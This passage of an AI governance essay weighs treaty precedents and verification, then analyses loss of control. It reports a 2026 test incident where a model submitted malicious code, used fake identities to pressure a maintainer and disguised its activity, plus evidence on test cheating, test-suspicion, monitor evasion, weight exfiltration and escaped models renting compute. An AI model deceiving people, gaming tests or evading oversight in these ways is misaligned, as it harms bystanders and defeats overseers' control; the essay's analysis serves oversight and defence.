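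Feakes and colleagues, however, cite a detailed history of the protocol talks that found negotiators were looking for a "single treaty silver-bullet". The political scientist Thomas Bernauer had pointed out in 1993 that governments could deal with chemical weapons through a series of partial agreements, such as wider export controls, better procedures for investigating alleged attacks and regional zones without the weapons. Feakes and colleagues think a similar approach would have been possible for biological weapons, but governments neglected almost everything else while the talks lasted.

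After the talks collapsed, the treaty's members began holding yearly meetings on practical subjects. In 2005 they discussed codes of conduct for scientists and let 23 scientific and professional bodies take part as guests. Expectations had been very low, but Feakes and colleagues judge the programme a significant innovation. Governments could have done most of this during the 1990s. A six-year AI treaty negotiation could do similar damage if officials put off incident reporting or DNA screening because they expected a treaty.

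The history of chemical weapons suggests that partial measures and a verified ban are less opposed than either camp implies. Countries banned the use of these weapons in 1925, started coordinating export controls in 1985 and gave the UN Secretary-General power to investigate alleged attacks in the late 1980s. A full treaty with inspectors followed in 1993. The partial measures did not prevent the treaty, and they still operate alongside it. This is probably the best precedent for AI, though the full treaty came 68 years after the first ban.

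Nuclear history helps explain why a treaty is hard to reach now. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers similarly see restraint as in their own interest.

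An American proposal to freeze AI development today would have the same defect as the Baruch Plan, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. The two governments might find it easier to agree on dangers that threaten both equally, such as a terrorist using a model to start a pandemic or their own AI systems escaping control.

### Could anyone check?

A large AI data centre is harder for a government to hide than a biological weapons programme, which can operate in an ordinary-looking laboratory. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment, and satellites can detect the buildings and their heat.

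However, electricity use alone does not show what a data centre is doing. Climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify them as AI training. Smaller training runs are much harder to spot. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

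Inspectors would get much better evidence from meters inside the chips. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would subtract from a licensed allowance of computation and help shut the chip down when the allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

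Nobody has built a working version of these hardware meters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034. By then China may make enough of its own chips to ignore the meters. Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed.

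He does not think the hardware has to be impossible to defeat. Anyone can break the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers, but a broken seal shows the inspectors where to look. AI inspectors could use the same standard and also check where chips are located.

AI software is harder to verify than biological or nuclear material. A trained model's weights fit on a few portable drives, and copying them removes nothing from an inventory. Inspectors could confirm that a country had stopped training large models without knowing which trained models it already had.

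Improvements in training would also weaken any fixed limit on computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued for five and a half years, the shortest time in which chip meters might become common, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 300:

10²⁵ ÷ 304 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

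Thirty-two H100s, which fit in four ordinary servers, could do that in a month running at 40 per cent of their top speed. The trend may well slow before then, but even half that rate would cause trouble for a treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to keep lowering the limit, based on tests of what models can do with less computation. Each reduction would be politically harder than the last because it would bring more companies, universities and buildings under inspection.

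Verified agreements have also failed. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, much as defectors had exposed the Soviet biological programme. But in Iran, international inspectors then went in and found violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that led to a deal in 2015. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they seldom discover anything by themselves, because they allow governments to follow up a tip and act on it together.

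For the next few years, a treaty could probably verify the location and approximate use of the largest data centres and not much else. Governments could instead copy Security Council Resolution 1540, which needed no inspectors or national ratifications. A similar resolution on AI could oblige every state to make frontier developers protect their models from theft, test them for help with weapons and report serious incidents. The United States and China can both veto such a resolution, but if they agreed on one, the Council could adopt it within months. A government could still accept the obligations and cheat, as with the BWC, but the resolution would at least establish that cheating was wrong, which no international rule on frontier AI does now.

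## Whether the layers can handle loss of control

Governments and companies built most of the layers with human adversaries in mind. A chip smuggler or a terrorist using a chatbot has to get something from another party, which can refuse. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes may already have what it needs, because it runs on the developer's chips and may have access to the developer's files.

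### How this danger differs from misuse

Someone who wants to misuse a model has to wait until its developer sells access, publishes the weights or loses them to a thief. Most safeguards operate at that point. Loss of control can begin earlier, during training or while the developer's own engineers are using the model. At that stage there are no customers to check, and governments may not know the model exists.

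When a developer loses control of a model, there may also be nobody to deter. Pearson meant his web to convince a government or group that a biological weapon was not worth the risk of discovery. A fine can make a developer more careful, but there is little reason to think it would restrain a model already acting outside its instructions. The laws therefore depend on the developer noticing the problem and still being able to stop it.

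Apollo Research tried to make the term more precise in November 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They proposed three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain;
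- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A deviation is an event that causes up to about $1.4 billion of damage, a limit adapted from a US government assessment of national emergencies. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, and four end in extinction, so the reviewed literature contains little about the smaller failures that developers now report. The scale also uses one cost estimate to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A program that nobody could delete but that did little damage would therefore rank as a deviation, although it might be an important warning.

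Official definitions of loss of control differ too. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding tool that erased a company's live database after being told to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European Code of Practice, but not under the International AI Safety Report, whose definition requires no clear path to regaining control. They worry that a loose definition will produce false alarms and make people dismiss the whole subject.

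Some researchers think the danger is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations adopt AI slowly and can control it with familiar methods such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They criticised the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control experiments and describing models in human terms. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that current systems lack the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control.

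That finding is probably still right about permanent, worldwide loss of control. The complaint that the evidence was anecdotal was fair in 2025 but is somewhat weaker now, because researchers run the same scenario many times on many models and some of the 2026 incidents happened on the real internet.

### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case began in July 2026 as a routine test, a hacking exercise in which AISI had seven models look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)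 confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

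Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but they also hadn't been told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means, but the misbehaviour also occurred in runs without that error.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security system flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On Apollo's scale this was a deviation, though it came close to being worse. AISI concedes that in several cases the safety margin depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

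Other developers had similar accidents, but the causes differed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by mistake and AISI had done so on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure was that nobody was watching, and said "you just don't test without monitoring."

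AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's progress summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly whether attacking would do harm. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would do harm once the summary included about four of the facts. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run with all 16 facts included. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

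The model often justified its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated. One piece of evidence it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured continuing the task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

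They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type, and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are more reassuring than others. Judging by their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and later Anthropic models mostly treated the attack as harmful or out of bounds. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 might get past the obstacles.

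### From training to spread

Suppose an American company trains a model in its own data centre, uses it to help write the next model, and then sells access to it. At some point the model begins to act against its instructions and hide the fact. The layers would have different chances to help at each stage.

| | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Spread outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit which foreign companies can train | No effect | No effect | Could show where some chips are, not what runs on them |
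| Cloud customer checks | None on the company's own chips | None | None | Might expose a false identity |
| Developer framework | Tests at intervals | Monitoring and limits on access | Decision to release | Response plan, if it has one |
| Government testing | Rare | Rare | By agreement | Help with the investigation |
| National laws | Notice to the European Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | Periodic summary to California | Incident reports; European power of recall | Incident reports |
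| Likeliest to notice | Training staff | Engineers, monitoring software, outside assessors | Testers and users | Victims and cloud companies |
| Able to stop it | The company | The company | The company, the Commission and perhaps the US Commerce Department | No single body |

Trouble may start in training because developers reward models for results, so a model that passes a software test by tampering with it gets the same reward as one that does the work honestly. Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

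Cheating is common, but its frequency varies widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In an earlier analysis of its hacking exercises, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Both results suggest that cheating depends a good deal on how developers train their models, so developers can reduce it. They also mean that a good result for one company's model is little evidence of how another company's models will behave, or even the same company's next model.

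At this stage almost nobody outside the company could notice. The European Commission may know that a large training run is under way, but it can't tell from that what the model has learned.

Internal deployment is more dangerous because the company now gives the model real work, with access to code, data and passwords. A model that helps with safety research could also weaken the tests meant to catch its successors. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of this situation. The early results were encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models used as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, although two of them often refused to help with safety research. But those models were of the Claude Opus 4.5 generation, which came before the July incidents.

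*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a method from safety engineering to the ways that overseers fail. In one scenario, a system's good behaviour creates a risk because its supervisor stops checking work that has always been fine. In another, the supervisor sees what the system is doing but has no category for that kind of harm.

Anthropic's search of its records shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No regulator could have searched nearly as well,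 but this search came about seven months after the January break-in.

California's law would have helped little, because the company sends the state summaries of internal risk only about every three months. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic might hear of such a problem sooner. They could publish a warning, but only the company could switch the model off.

After a model is released, more people might notice problems with it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI found that the model attacked outsiders in simulations more often than its two predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI could not delay the release, but the developer of a hosted model can still switch it off if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because copies spread as soon as it is released.

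The last stage begins if a copy of the model runs somewhere its developer does not control. The model's weights would first have to be transferred out of the developer's systems. At 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, this takes about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 13 days, which gives someone time to notice it. Anthropic announced limits like this in May 2025 as a defence against thieves. They should work equally well against a model that is copying itself, because they depend on the size of the file, not on who is sending it.

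### An AI system that rents computers

An escaped model would also need somewhere to run. The two eight-chip servers that can hold Kimi K3 would cost about $23,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. The model might get the money by theft or fraud, or avoid paying by taking over someone else's cloud account, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency.

The American rule of November 2026 would almost certainly miss it. The rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and an AI system has no headquarters or parent. If it used a stolen American account, the provider would see an American customer. Even if the account were in a Chinese company's name, 16 chips would be far below the limit of about 758 H100s. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would not have caught a stolen American account either.

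A check that requires proof of a living person has a better chance of working. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the skills a model would need to spread by itself. Models from early 2025 could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks. In the more recent simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 sometimes abandoned an attack because it could not get an email address or solve a CAPTCHA.

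Models have already gotten past this barrier. In the real incident, Mythos 5 created several accounts on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. A model can also get a person to help. During OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 in 2023, the model persuaded a hired worker to solve such a puzzle by pretending to have poor eyesight. A video call or a visit to an office would be harder to fake or delegate, but few cloud companies would ask that of a customer who wants 16 chips.

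Providers could look at behaviour as well as identity. A new customer who uploads more than a terabyte, runs the machines continuously and pays from an unusual source is worth checking, whether the customer is a thief with a stolen model or the model itself.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers' frameworks, government institutes, European risk reports and private auditors all depend on testing models. Evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, can therefore weaken all four at once. It does not affect chip controls or customer checks, but those do the least to address loss of control.

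In a precedent from the car industry, Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas training may unintentionally produce an AI model that behaves differently when tested.

Recent results from Claude Mythos 5.2 show how hard this makes it to interpret a good score. In tests using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)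 reports a separate government test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 were just as prone to break out as Mythos 5 but never did so when it suspected a test. If it suspected one 96 per cent of the time, testers would see it break out in this share of scenarios:

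0.04 × 39 ≈ 1.6 per cent

That is lower than the 3.1 per cent Anthropic measured, so suspicion alone could in principle explain the whole improvement, though it probably doesn't, because the two figures come from different tests and nobody has shown that suspicion has so complete an effect. Evaluators cannot tell from the scores whether a model is better or just more suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own results, in which the later Anthropic models attacked less and suspected a test of alignment far more often. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs.

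A model that suspects it is being tested tends to hold back, but suspicion can also make its behaviour worse, because believing that the people around it are simulated gives it an excuse to attack them. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of the simulated runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its attack rate of 32 per cent hard to interpret. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly made a similar claim about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

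Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. This could help them detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, and perhaps suppress that suspicion during the test. Government institutes and private assessors usually have less white-box access than the developer.

Monitoring models in real use is the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road. Commonly, another AI model checks what they do and reads the reasoning they write down. This too is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. According to 凤凰网科技's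 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six.

In another of those tests, researchers asked models to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it tried, it got out unnoticed 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it succeeded in about 16 per cent of all runs. These figures measure what the model can do when asked, so they don't conflict with the 3.1 per cent, which measures what it did unasked. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse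 by itself.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers reacted to the summer's incidents by locking systems down, while their ability to detect loss of control fell behind. The July case supports her argument. Anthropic judged that its monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident of its own, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate.

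### Whether alignment methods fail together

If testing and monitoring become less reliable, more depends on whether developers can train models to behave well. Developers use several training methods and hope that one will work where another fails.

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined that hope in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They considered which of seven alignment methods would fail under each of seven conditions. Their analysis is conceptual, so it identifies which methods might fail under the same conditions but does not measure probabilities.

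Two of the most common methods overlap. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the other uses ratings from a second AI model. Both reward whatever the rater approves of, so a model that behaves well only when it expects a rating can defeat both. A method that examines the model's internal state does not depend on outward behaviour in the same way and might catch what these two miss, although researchers only partly understand those internal states. A developer therefore gains less from adding a third method based on ratings than from adding a method of a different kind.

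Evidence on how alignment training carries over to new situations supports the same conclusion. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), from Anthropic, reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the company's principles, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test without improving its results in separate audits. A developer that judged this training by the test alone would have thought it had solved the problem.

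Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding, which was only that some training carries over. Mythos 5 fits Lindsey's description, because it often answered correctly about the maintainer when AISI questioned it directly, but those answers made no difference to what it did during a long and difficult task.

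The defences against loss of control are less independent of each other than the defences against misuse. A refusal, a filter and a DNA seller's identity check work against a human attacker in quite different ways. With a misaligned model, the training, the tests and much of the monitoring all depend on the model's visible behaviour being a good guide to what it will do later.

### The comparison with laboratory accidents

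Biosafety specialists could reply that their field has always dealt with dangers that start inside the institution. A virus belongs to no country and cannot be deterred, but laboratories, which rely on containment, inspection and reporting, handle thousands of dangerous samples with few serious accidents.

AISI's response in July followed a similar pattern. It stopped the work, told GitHub and others affected, published an account and asked METR for an independent review. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around 1 October, including monitoring during tests and tighter control of internet access. In its later summary, AISI (2026) adopted the basic rule of a good laboratory, that containment must hold even if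 what is inside behaves unexpectedly.

AISI did all this voluntarily, but the history of biological laboratories shows why voluntary action is not enough. In August 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. A government institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and neither had repaired the drains. The ministry that licensed and inspected the laboratories was also a major funder of the institute's work. An official review recommended separating those roles, and Britain's workplace safety regulator took over the inspections.

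Oversight of frontier AI today looks more like Pirbright's before the accident than after it. Developers maintain and mostly inspect their own containment, and the outside assessors they let in cannot order repairs. Reporting rules also cover less than they do in biosafety. An American laboratory that works with a listed pathogen must report a release to the government immediately, even if nobody falls ill, whereas California's definition of an AI incident excludes most events without casualties or enormous losses. Governments could adopt biosafety's approach to inspection and reporting without first settling the hard questions about alignment.

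Containment will be harder to copy from virus laboratories. A virus escapes through a leak that happens to exist, whereas an AI agent can search for one and try another route if the first is blocked. A model may also behave differently when it is being inspected, which a virus does not do. Developers use models in safety research, so a model could help shape the safeguards meant to contain it. Developers also build models to connect them to customers' email, code and bank accounts, while laboratories never plan to release their samples. After a model is released, containment consists only of limits on what it may do in those systems.

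Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on those limits. They recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, an old principle in computer security. For example, a system that schedules repairs for an electricity company needs to read the state of the network, but not to switch parts of it off. This approach works even if nobody knows why a model might misbehave. But an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, so customers will be tempted to grant more.

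### What emergency plans exist

No government appears to have published a full plan for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, but parts of one exist. These include the European Commission's power of recall and the reporting channel that the United States and China agreed to set up. Large developers in California must describe in their frameworks how they will respond to serious incidents. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the American cybersecurity agency to add AI to its guides for handling computer break-ins.

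*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, examines what an emergency response to loss of control would need. Its recommendations to governments and developers include better protection for model weights and stronger safety cultures inside companies. Stix and colleagues also want response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. They think society is likely to reach a point at which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster if something triggers it, and that society would then have to prevent such triggers indefinitely. Their forecast depends on AI continuing to improve and organisations continuing to give it access, both of which have happened since they wrote.

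The options become much worse once copies of the system have spread. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, considered last resorts such as shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other software to hunt the system down. He found none that governments could count on, and the first two would themselves do enormous damage.

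An effective plan would therefore have to work in the first hours. It would need to specify who can order a developer to stop a model it uses only internally, which cloud companies must answer a call at night, and what evidence is enough to act on. The June letter showed that the US government can act in an evening, but the letter went to one cooperative company and concerned models that everyone knew were running. AISI could end its incident within an hour because it owned the machines, knew which tests were running on them and needed nobody's permission to stop them. Nobody would be in that position if copies of a model were running at several cloud companies in different countries.
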